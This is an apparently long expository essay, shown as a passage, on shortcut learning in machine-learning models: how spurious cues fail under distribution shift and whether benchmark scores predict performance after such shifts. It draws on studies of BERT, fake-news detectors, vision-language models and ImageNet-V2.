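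The range of inputs on which a mechanism works is therefore a better standard than its resemblance to human thought. Millière and Rathkopf accept this, and write that what matters is whether a model has learned "a robust, generalizable strategy". Gigerenzer's defence of human heuristics also depended on where people use them. People would do badly by the stricter standard too. The children in Siegler's study mixed memory, counting and guessing, and nobody concluded that they weren't doing arithmetic.

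Millière and Rathkopf also warn against the opposite mistake, which is to treat every failure as proof that an ability is missing. Like the psychologists who study infants, they distinguish competence from performance. Several things can prevent a competent model from performing well:

- **The test may demand something extra.** Language models often do better at grammar when researchers compare the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect sentence than when they ask which sentence is better.
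- **The model may have too little room to compute.** Llama had to answer in one step, which is like asking a person to multiply in their head. Its neurons therefore tell us little about how a current reasoning model calculates when it can write out each step.
- **Another mechanism may interfere.** Small networks trained on modular addition (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock) can develop a general method while memorized answers still spoil their results on new sums.

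Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers can sometimes isolate the competent circuit and show that it works. This is their reply to the objection that a method other processes disrupt so easily is just fragile. Without such evidence, people could blame any failure on interference, and no one could refute the claim that a model has a hidden ability.

The experiments with digits and code come close to providing such evidence. If Llama gets a product wrong when the question is written in digits but right when it is written as code, it can evidently do that multiplication, and something about the digit form interferes. Rewriting the question as code may then be enough to fix the problem, and teaching the model more multiplication may not help.

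## How do shortcuts fail when the inputs change?

The effect of a distribution shift on a shortcut depends on what happens to the cue. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions from a single cue and guesses when the cue is missing. If a share s of the questions contain the cue, and it points to the right answer in a share r of those, then

accuracy = sr + ½(1 − s)

| What happens to the cue | s | r | Accuracy |
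|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original benchmark) | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| It disappears | 0% | – | 50% |
| It remains but usually points to the wrong answer | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| It remains, but exceptions become more common | 100% | 70% | 70% |

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes a case where the cue was no longer available. BERT models had relied on words such as "all" and "some" to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and they did badly on problems where those words didn't help. On HANS, BERT's cue was still there but pointed to the wrong answer. In the travel example, exceptions became common when the questions came from a garage's customers.

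When its cue is missing, a model may give the same answer every time instead of guessing at random. For example, a program might learn to answer "cow" if it detects grass and "camel" otherwise. On pictures without grass, it would get every camel right and every cow wrong, so its accuracy would depend on how many of the pictures showed camels.

### Why these failures are often silent

A shortcut usually doesn't check whether its cue still works. The program that looks for grass runs the same computation on an image of a beach as on one of a field, and returns an answer either way. A language model can likewise write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. The people using it often can't tell that the answer is wrong, because they didn't know the answer when they asked.

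Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, showed that a model's written steps can be right when its answer is wrong, and vice versa. They trained small language models from scratch to transform strings of letters and write down each step. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Doing them in that order turns APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN. Doing them in the opposite order turns APPLE into PPLEA and then also CCYRN.

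Models trained on only one order got every final answer right but every intermediate step wrong when tested on the other order. In another test, models were trained on three of the four possible two-step combinations and tested on the fourth. They always wrote the correct intermediate step, but only 0.01% of their final answers were right, so checking the reasoning without the final answer would have missed nearly every error. These models were trained only on letter puzzles, so the figures don't apply to commercial chatbots.

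Asking a model how sure it is may not reveal a failed shortcut either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports no clear difference between models' stated confidence in right and wrong answers. For one group of wrong answers, the models' confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user, but as high as 60% when it was their own. The study did not specifically test distribution shift, but it gives little reason to expect a model to report low confidence when a shortcut fails.

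### The same logic problems, drawn in two ways

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on small logic problems. Each problem lists facts about Alice and rules such as "if Alice is smart and cautious, she is sad", then asks whether a particular statement follows. Solving a problem takes up to six reasoning steps. The researchers also set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every problem, which proved that the model was large enough to represent the intended method.

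They then trained BERT in the ordinary way on problems drawn by one of two methods:

- **Rule-priority sampling** chooses facts and rules at random, then works out which statements follow from them.
- **Label-priority sampling** first decides at random which statements are true, then chooses random facts and rules that fit.

Both sampling methods can produce every problem in the set, and each problem has the same right answer whichever method produced it. The methods differ only in how likely they are to produce each problem, so a model that had learned the intended rule would do well on both samples.

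| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

On six-step problems, the model trained on rule-priority problems fell from 95.5% to 57.3%, when tossing a coin would get 50%.

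One feature BERT had used was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable from Alice's description, but never fewer, so the answer tends to be "true" more often in problems with more rules. In the rule-priority sample, the answer was "true" for about 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. The label-priority sample has the same tendency, but its strength follows a different pattern.

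To check that BERT was using this feature, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rule-priority sample in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. On this balanced version, the original model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A model trained on the balanced version scored 68.1% on label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model. The number of rules therefore explains part of the failure, but a model trained without that cue still got almost a third of these problems wrong.

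Other features also predict the answer, such as the number of facts and the average number of conditions in a rule. Removing several at once quickly becomes expensive. If a share p of the problems in some group have the answer "true", balancing the group means discarding "true" problems until only 2(1 − p) of the group remains. The researchers therefore have to generate

1 / [2(1 − p)]

times as many problems to end up with the same number. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were "true", so they would need about five times as many. For problems that also had a particular range of conditions per rule and exactly 58 rules, the share was 99.1%, and they would need about 56 times as many.

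More varied training data did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on a mixture of both samples, it scored 95.6% on six-step problems from that mixture. They then changed label-priority sampling slightly so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs, and accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

They concluded that BERT had not learned to reason. But it had learned something that worked on short problems, since the model trained on rule-priority problems scored over 99% on two-step problems from both samples. BERT is also an old model that has to answer without writing out steps, so the result does not show how current models solve such problems. Newer models still have uneven results on logic. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* found that accuracy dropped sharply when a problem's logical structure changed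 but its surface statistics did not. Some of those changes may simply have made the problems harder.

### A fake-news detector that learned publishers

The logic problems were artificial, but *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, September 2026) found a similar failure in a widely used collection of news articles. The audit examined about 45,000 articles that researchers use to train fake-news detectors. All the real articles came from Reuters, and the fake ones came from other outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A detector could therefore score well by recognising Reuters' style, without judging whether anything was true.

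The words that best predicted "real" included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports. "Video" and "Getty Images" predicted "fake". A program given only each article's subject label scored 100%, because real and fake articles never shared a label.

Verma removed the subject labels, Reuters' name and duplicate articles, then compared two detectors. The first was a linear model, which adds up weighted counts of words and word pairs. The second was DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that is still far larger than the linear model. In the standard test, the training and test articles came from the same random mixture. In the shifted test, the detectors trained on Reuters' coverage of US politics and three categories of fake news, then classified Reuters' world news and three other categories of fake news.

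The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of articles flagged as fake that are fake) with recall (the share of fakes that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1, standard test | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| F1, shifted test | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| F1, shifted test with the original share of fakes | 0.943 | 0.689 |
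| Average precision, standard test | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Average precision, shifted test | 0.948 | 0.871 |

Part of the fall in F1 came from a change in the share of fakes, not from shortcuts. Fakes made up 46% of the standard test but 12% of the shifted one. When fakes are rarer, a detector with the same error rates raises more false alarms for each fake it catches, so its precision falls. Restoring the original share of fakes recovered most of the F1 that the linear model had lost. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real articles without depending on a cut-off, fell by 5.2 points for the linear model and 12.9 for DistilBERT.

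DistilBERT still caught almost every fake in the shifted test, but it also flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake, compared with about 5% for the linear model. DistilBERT's validation score of 0.9995 did not reveal this problem because the validation articles, which were used to choose the final version, came from the same categories as its training data.

Verma attributes DistilBERT's larger drop in performance to training data that didn't require it to learn anything about truth. No publisher supplied both true and false articles, so a rule based on the publisher fitted the labels as well as one based on truth, and was much easier to learn. DistilBERT, the more powerful model, used its extra capacity to fit this shortcut more closely, so it scored slightly higher than the weaker model on the standard test but dropped further when the shortcut stopped working.

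That is plausible, but publisher style can't fully explain the result. Reuters wrote the real articles in both parts of the shifted test, so a detector that had learned only to recognise Reuters should have kept working. DistilBERT apparently learned something narrower, perhaps what Reuters' coverage of US politics looks like. Verma acknowledges that the test changed topic and source together. DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits that the linear model did not, which may have given it more cues to style. The larger loss recurred in all five training runs, but the evidence comes from only one model and one collection.

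Both detectors performed almost as well when tested on articles published later than their training articles. The publishers' styles hardly changed over the period, so the shortcut kept working. When Verma tested the detectors on 1,267 short political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the cues were of almost no use. A randomly chosen false statement got a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen true one only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both detectors were less accurate than a program that always answered "real". The statements were much shorter than the training articles, which may have contributed to the poor results.

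### Sentence form as a clue to the subject

Developers train general-purpose models on far more varied data, but particular kinds of sentence may still tend to occur with particular subjects. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, further on facts from Wikipedia. They wrote the facts about each type of relation using a distinctive sequence of parts of speech. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, while facts about genre used a different but equally vague form.

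They then tested the models on the same facts in their usual form and in a form that belonged to another subject.

| Model | Usual form | Another subject's form |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 93% | 42% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 92% | 51% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 94% | 40% |

The models still gave the right answers when the sentences had their usual form, so they had not lost the facts. When the researchers kept that form but replaced key words with their opposites, the models gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. They did so only 13% to 24% of the time when the form was filled with random words, so sentence form alone did not explain the result.

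The researchers looked for the same effect in existing models, using tasks such as deciding whether a tweet is positive or negative. They sorted the instructions for each task by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording, then replaced some words with synonyms. With the synonyms, GPT-4o got 69% right on the instructions that had worked and 36% on the others. OLMo-2 7B got 85% and 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick got 33% on both.

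This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Instructions that work in one wording are likely to work in a similar one, so a gap could appear just because some instructions were clearer than others. Shaib and colleagues also call their results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative, because they could not confirm that either model had trained on these tasks. They recommend training on more varied sentence forms within each subject, but did not test whether this would help.

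### Misleading objects in pictures

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a repair for shortcuts in models that answer questions about images. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by a misleading feature. For instance, a model might answer that it is raining because someone in the image is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining.

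GPT-4o picked out possible spurious correlations, and people checked them. The researchers then generated images with and without each suspected feature, and kept a correlation only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 correlations, each with one original image and ten artificial ones.

On the original images, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. Scores ranged from 15% for GPT-4o to 38% for the best two models, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The below-chance scores suggest that the misleading features drew the models towards particular wrong answers.

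The researchers' choice of images exaggerates this. GPT-4o's score was bound to be low because every image came from its errors, and other models probably share many of them. With only 124 images, 38% is also too close to 40.7% to distinguish from guessing. The artificial images are a fairer test for models that weren't used in the selection. OpenAI's o3 got 50% of those right, compared with 85% of the ordinary questions.

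The researchers retrained two models on artificial images that contained some of the correlations, then tested them on correlations that were not in the training set.

| Model and training | Original images, unseen correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| After training on misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| After training on misleading and ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% |
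| Llama 3.2 11B, before | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| After training on misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| After training on misleading and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking past the dominant feature, and that ordinary accuracy fell because shortcuts had been contributing to it. But every training image contained a feature that pointed to the wrong answer, so a model could have learned the opposite heuristic, to avoid whatever answer the scene most obviously suggests. That would also raise accuracy on unseen correlations and lower it on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, so the scores don't show which explanation is correct.

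A simple warning was less effective, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions less, by two points. Telling GPT-4o in the prompt to describe possible misleading features and not rely on them raised its accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%.

### How seeing more can make a wrong rule easier to learn

Another possible remedy is to hide the cue. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a model on problems with several parts. In ordinary chain of thought, the model sees all its earlier work at every step. A recursive model starts each subproblem in an empty context and passes back only the answer. To work out (2 × 2)² + 1, for instance, it might calculate 2 × 2 in one context, square the result in another, and then add 1.

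Their theory assumes that a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits all its training examples, with length measured in bits. If the rule is L bits long and fits n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

A 100-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples would, with 99% probability, have an error rate below 0.75% on new examples from the same source. This guarantee applies equally to the intended rule and to a shortcut, but it doesn't cover examples from other sources.

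Suppose the intended rule is to accept any string of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training data include every string of up to four digits. Of these, only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" fits all the data and may be shorter than the intended rule, but it rejects 000111.

A model that sees the whole record can still learn the intended rule, but it can also learn rules that use text from outside the current subproblem. One of those wrong rules may be shorter than the intended one, and so easier to learn.

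Researchers trained small recursive and ordinary models on arithmetic problems that contained a planted cue. In one version, a number from an early subproblem always matched the final answer during training. Both models scored 100% on new problems where the number still matched. When it no longer matched, the recursive model got 87.3% right and the ordinary one 7.0%. The ordinary model gave the planted number 92.7% of the time, so almost all its errors came from following the shortcut. In the same test with five other cues, the ordinary model scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive one at least 86%.

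The researchers' summary, "coverage can hurt", refers to how much of each record the model receives, not to how varied the training data is. More varied examples can rule out a shortcut by including cases where it fails, as adding 000111 would do here, but the logic experiments show that a new mixture of examples can still leave other shortcuts in place.

Hiding a cue also works only if the model doesn't need the information that contains it. BERT had to read the rules to solve the logic problems, so nobody could have hidden the number of rules from it. The style of a news article is just as hard to separate from its content. When Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative single words from the articles, a linear detector's F1 on the standard test fell only from 0.981 to 0.926.

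## Does a benchmark score predict performance after a shift?

In many studies, the models that score best on a benchmark also do best on new data, even though all of them do worse than they did on the benchmark. A benchmark score can therefore help in choosing a model for a new setting. Verma's two fake-news detectors were an exception, since the one that did better on the standard test did worse than the other after the shift.

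### A second ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2, a new test set as similar as possible to the original. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, and paid crowd workers to check them under nearly the same instructions. ImageNet-V2 is the variant that people can hardly tell from the original.

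Models from a decade of research scored about 11 to 14 points lower on the new test than on the old one. The best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking barely changed. The model that came first on the old test came third on the new one, and AlexNet was 64th on both.

An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. The new scores were close to

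new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, each point was worth 1.7. Tuning might still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.

Recht and colleagues thought the more likely cause was a detail of how people had selected the photographs. Several workers had judged whether each photograph showed a given object, and the researchers built three versions of the new test using different rules for how many had to say yes.

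| Rule for choosing photographs | Average share of workers who said yes | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% said yes | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest share in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three versions, and old scores predicted new ones well in each. Someone who knew only the old scores could therefore have predicted how the models would rank, but not whether their accuracy would rise by 2 points or fall by 12.

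### What the straight line means

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models and many kinds of shift, including added fog, later satellite images and wildlife cameras in new places. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the original data. For most shifts, the points lay close to a straight line.

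They drew both axes on a probit scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. This makes sense because going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly affects them. The scale uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v

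Suppose the slope u is 1 and v is −0.5. A model with 84% accuracy on the original data would get 69% on the new data, and one with 97.7% would get 93%. Both lose accuracy, but the better model stays ahead. If the slope were zero, models with higher benchmark scores would do no better on the new data, and if it were negative, they would do worse.

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data (on the probit scale) that the line accounts for. It was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, 0.990 for fog and 0.984 for the satellite images. A high R² means that the points are close to the line, but not whether the line slopes up or down. Changing the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line.

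Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that would produce such lines. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, each AI model has a single level of skill s, and the AI model is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy on any test set is then a linear function of skill, so accuracy on one test set is a linear function of accuracy on another. A harder test lowers the line, and a test whose examples vary more in difficulty flattens it.

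Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The illustration assumes that one number describes how good a model is on all the inputs in the test. A shortcut breaks that assumption by making a model better on some inputs and worse on others.

The line also had exceptions. Adding ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures reduced R² to 0.44. There was no clear line on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals that models check for breast cancer. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the original hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on images from a new one.

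### From averages to single questions

Even a perfect linear fit would predict only a model's average score. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on AIME, a school mathematics competition, does not give an informed estimate of its chance of solving a particular problem, even if we know that the problem is very easy or very hard.

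Their alternative, ADeLe, rates each question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or understanding other people's minds. The scales run from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales.

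Testing a model on these questions measures its ability on each scale, and comparing those abilities with a question's demands predicts whether the model will answer it correctly. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2.

To predict whether a model would answer a single question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on the demand levels and the results of 15 language models. It predicted better than programs that used the question's text directly, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This is the best evidence here that test results can support predictions about individual answers after a shift.

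Shortcuts are a difficult case for this method. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the demands as what "a fully competent solver" needs to answer correctly, but a model that takes a shortcut may respond to something such a solver would ignore. For example, a model might have to judge whether "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" and, in a second question, whether it implies "The doctor paid the actor". The two questions use the same words and seem to demand the same grammar, so their profiles should be almost identical. But a model that answers "implied" whenever the words match will get the first right and the second wrong.

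### Equal scores, different failures

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, the sentence task described earlier. They varied only the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on HANS items that swapped the subject and object of a sentence.

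Any two versions also agreed on an average of 93.1% of individual MNLI questions, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 questions. One version's mistakes on MNLI would therefore have helped to predict another version's mistakes there, but not how that other version would handle swapped sentences.

The versions' results varied much less on most other parts of HANS, so chance did not determine everything they learned. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) suggests that the versions' features were similar in the early layers and diverged in the last ones.

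D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data, just as the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one. In image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, D'Amour and colleagues found that arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, changed how models behaved on new kinds of input without changing their held-out scores.

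They distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the benchmark and the intended use. In one such conflict, a program for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected some of the doctors' judgement, so a model needed them to get the best possible score, and retraining would probably produce the same fault. With underspecification, an equally high-scoring model without the fault may exist, and retraining might produce it. A developer can then avoid the fault without losing accuracy on the benchmark, but needs another test to tell the models apart.

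That other test may not settle the matter either. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models on one collection of sentence pairs and tested them on seven others. These are some of the results for the largest version of each of two models, after training on 128 examples from a collection called SNLI:

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
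|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as training) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Guessing would score 50% on each dataset. Someone choosing between the models by their SciTail scores alone would have picked OPT, but would have picked OLMo2 if they had tested only on PAWS.

Better models tend to do better on everything, which can make any two tests look related. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues followed each model through training and predicted its score on each new test from its score on the original one. They then checked whether a model that beat the prediction on one test also beat it on another. They found no consistent pattern. The same two tests could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because the study used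 few training examples. It also covered only one kind of task.

### When higher scores go with worse results

Models with higher benchmark scores can also perform worse after a shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the hospital images of Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of each of ten networks many times, for one to ten passes through the data. They also used a method that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features. Among models built on the same network, accuracy at the new hospital often fell as accuracy at the original ones rose. Four of five other data sets also showed inverse relations to some extent.

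Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the inverse pattern because of how they chose models. When they kept only the models trained for the full ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the pattern disappeared. Similarly, a developer who keeps only the models with top benchmark scores will discard any model that scores slightly lower on the benchmark but does better elsewhere. The study does not show how common such cases are, and its method for producing varied models makes them easier to find.

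Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified one set of conditions that can reverse the relation, so that models with higher benchmark scores do worse after a shift. They trained models on coloured digits and on satellite images in which the region was a clue to the label. The relation reversed when they also made many training labels wrong and trained the models until they reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, but it did not reverse with the clue alone.

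To reproduce a wrong label, a model must use details unrelated to the right answer, which makes it sensitive to changes in those details. In a simulation with wrong labels, more training data raised accuracy on the original data and lowered it after the shift. The researchers corrupted the labels of the satellite images with a probability of one half, which is probably far more than in most real data sets. When they stopped training before the models had memorized every label, accuracy on the original data and accuracy after the shift remained positively related, though more weakly.

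### A positive average can hide a reversal

Even where better scores go with better results overall, they may go with worse results for many of the inputs. Suppose model B beats model A on a benchmark, and a hospital then tries both on 1,000 new scans:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 600 scans of one kind | 75% | 70% |
| 400 scans of another kind | 60% | 85% |
| All 1,000 scans | 69% | 76% |

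B is better on average, as its score predicted, but worse on most of the scans.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in standard data sets. In one case, 1,800 models judged whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. Their accuracy before the shift had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all the scans from a new hospital system. For a subset of 55,000 of those scans (77%), the correlation was −0.60.

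The researchers had searched for scans that would reverse the correlation, so finding a reversal is less surprising than it sounds. But they chose the scans using some models and measured the correlation on others, so the reversal is unlikely to be a fluke. The scans that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal either.

It is less clear what the scans had in common. The finding category "Pleural Other" and some other characteristics were somewhat more frequent among them (68% against 61% for "Pleural Other"), but a hospital could hardly use these differences to recognise a risky scan. The reversal suggests a spurious feature but doesn't identify it. In their NeurIPS abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues rightly claim only that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples.

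The search also failed to produce a reversal in models that link images and text and had no special training on these data sets. Their correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of robustness, because both hospital systems may have been equally new or equally familiar to these models.

### Does the cue keep its meaning?

A small calculation can reproduce most of these patterns. Suppose a model follows a cue on a share w of the questions and tries to apply the intended rule on the rest. The cue is right with probability r, and the model's attempts at the intended rule are right with probability c. Then

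accuracy = wr + (1 − w)c

Now compare two models, a first and a second, that differ in only one respect:

| How the second model differs | Before the shift | After, if the cue is as reliable as before | After, if the cue is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is better at the intended rule | 82.5% → 92.5% | 82.5% → 92.5% | 40% → 50% |
| It relies more on a cue that beats its other efforts | 87% → 93% | 87% → 93% | 70% → 25% |
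| It relies more on a cue that only equals them | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% | 74% → 26% |

(In the first comparison w is 50%, r is 95% and c rises from 70% to 90%. In the others w rises from 20% to 80%, with r at 95% and c at 85%, then both at 90%.)

If a cue still predicts the label after the shift, the benchmark score remains a good guide to performance, however much the models rely on that cue. This probably helps to explain the results on ImageNet-V2, where photos of cows presumably still tend to show grass. If the cue becomes misleading, whether the score still predicts performance depends on how the models differ. Models that rely on the cue equally but differ in ability will keep their ranking, although they will all do badly. Models may therefore be using shortcuts even when those with higher benchmark scores also do better after the shift.

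If models differ mainly in how much they use the cue, their ranking by score can reverse after the shift, as it often did for the Camelyon17 models. If the cue predicts no better than the other heuristics the models use, their scores will be nearly equal before the shift and very different afterwards, as with the 100 versions of BERT.

Teney and colleagues informally arrange the patterns by the size of the shift. Under mild shifts, models with higher benchmark scores also perform better on the changed inputs. Under larger shifts, models with equal scores perform differently, or higher scores go with worse performance. Under extreme shifts, every model does badly. Whether a particular shortcut fails depends on whether its own cue still works, as the publishers' styles did for the fake-news detectors on later articles. The size of the shift is a reasonable first guess because a larger change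 is likely to disturb more cues.

Measuring a model's performance after a shift usually requires correct answers from the new setting. Some methods try to estimate it without them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), for example, estimates accuracy from how often models agree with one another, but models that share a shortcut can agree on the same wrong answer. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, reports that current ones fail on data sets where a strong spurious correlation defines the groups. They did much better on groups without one. The methods therefore seem least reliable when spurious correlations are strong, which is when a warning would be most useful.

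### Can a second data set reveal a shortcut?

Researchers often treat a good score on a data set from another source as evidence that a model doesn't rely on shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this for question answering, where a model has to find the answer in a given text. They ranked ten models in two ways, all trained on SQuAD, a popular collection of such questions.

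One ranking used accuracy on each of five other data sets. The other used five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, or choosing the first name in the text when the question begins with "who". For each shortcut, the researchers split SQuAD's own test questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and measured how much lower each model's accuracy was on the second group.

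They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With no ties, a τ of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half, as random rankings would.

| Data set used for the ranking | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average loss without the shortcuts, after training on this data set |
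|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Three of the new data sets ranked the models slightly more accurately than SQuAD's ordinary test did, and two ranked them much less accurately. A developer who relied on NaturalQuestions would have learned almost nothing about these shortcuts. Ten models are too few to separate 0.70 from 0.81 with any confidence, but both are far above 0.09.

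The last column helps explain how a model can pass a test on new data and still rely on a shortcut. The researchers trained the same type of model on each data set, and every version relied on at least some of the shortcuts they had found in models trained on SQuAD. Texts from different sources often repeat much of a question's wording where they answer it. Choosing an answer near those words can therefore work in a trivia collection as well as in an encyclopedia, and a model that does this may score well on both, even though the new data set is out-of-distribution in its topics and style.

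This can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was the best data set for ranking the models but one of the worst for training them. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between how well a data set ranked models and how well it trained them. They suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions ranked the models badly because their texts contain unusual formatting, such as markers between sections, and the scores mostly reflected how well each model handled it.

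Splitting a benchmark by whether a shortcut works is a more direct test than collecting new data, but researchers must already know the shortcut. Štefánik and colleagues found only seven shortcuts in earlier research on question answering, and five of these significantly affected most of the models they tested. They knew of only three for natural language inference, the task MNLI tests.

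## Do stronger models rely less on shortcuts?

Many of the clearest examples of shortcuts come from older models such as BERT, and stronger models might no longer need shortcuts. In *Line Goes Up?* (February 2025), Fodor argued that rising benchmark scores were no evidence of this.

Fodor thought scores could rise because models were learning better heuristics. A large model can pick up statistical patterns too complex for people to recognise, so it can score very well using superficial rules. One sign of this came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions and twice as well on the easier ones, whereas language models scored about the same on the hardest and easier questions. That suggests the models answered differently from experts, though a question that is hard for people because it needs an obscure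 fact may be easy for a model whose training data included that fact.

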